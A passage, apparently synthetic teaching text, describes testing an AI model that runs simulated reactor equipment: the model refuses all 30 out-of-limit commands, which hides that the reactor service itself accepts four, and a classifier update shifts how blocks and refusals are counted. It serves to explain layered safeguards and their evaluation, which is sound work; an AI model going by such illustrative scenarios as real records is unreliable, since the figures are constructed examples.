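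Finally, they test the reactor limits on the simulated equipment. They ask the assistant for 30 runs that exceed the approved temperature or quantity, and none starts. The log shows that the model declined all 30, so the reactor's own checks were never tested. When the testers send the same 30 commands straight to the reactor service, it accepts four. Somebody had written the temperature limit into the model's instructions but forgotten to set it in the software. The model's refusals had hidden this scoping fault, which the company should fix before connecting a real reactor.

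A month later the developer updates its classifier, and the company repeats the everyday requests on the full product with its original instructions. The classifier now blocks 8 requests instead of 20, but the model declines 13 instead of 11. The request-by-request record shows that the classifier used to block the two additional requests before the model could decline them. A manager who saw only the model's refusal count might wrongly think the model had become stricter.
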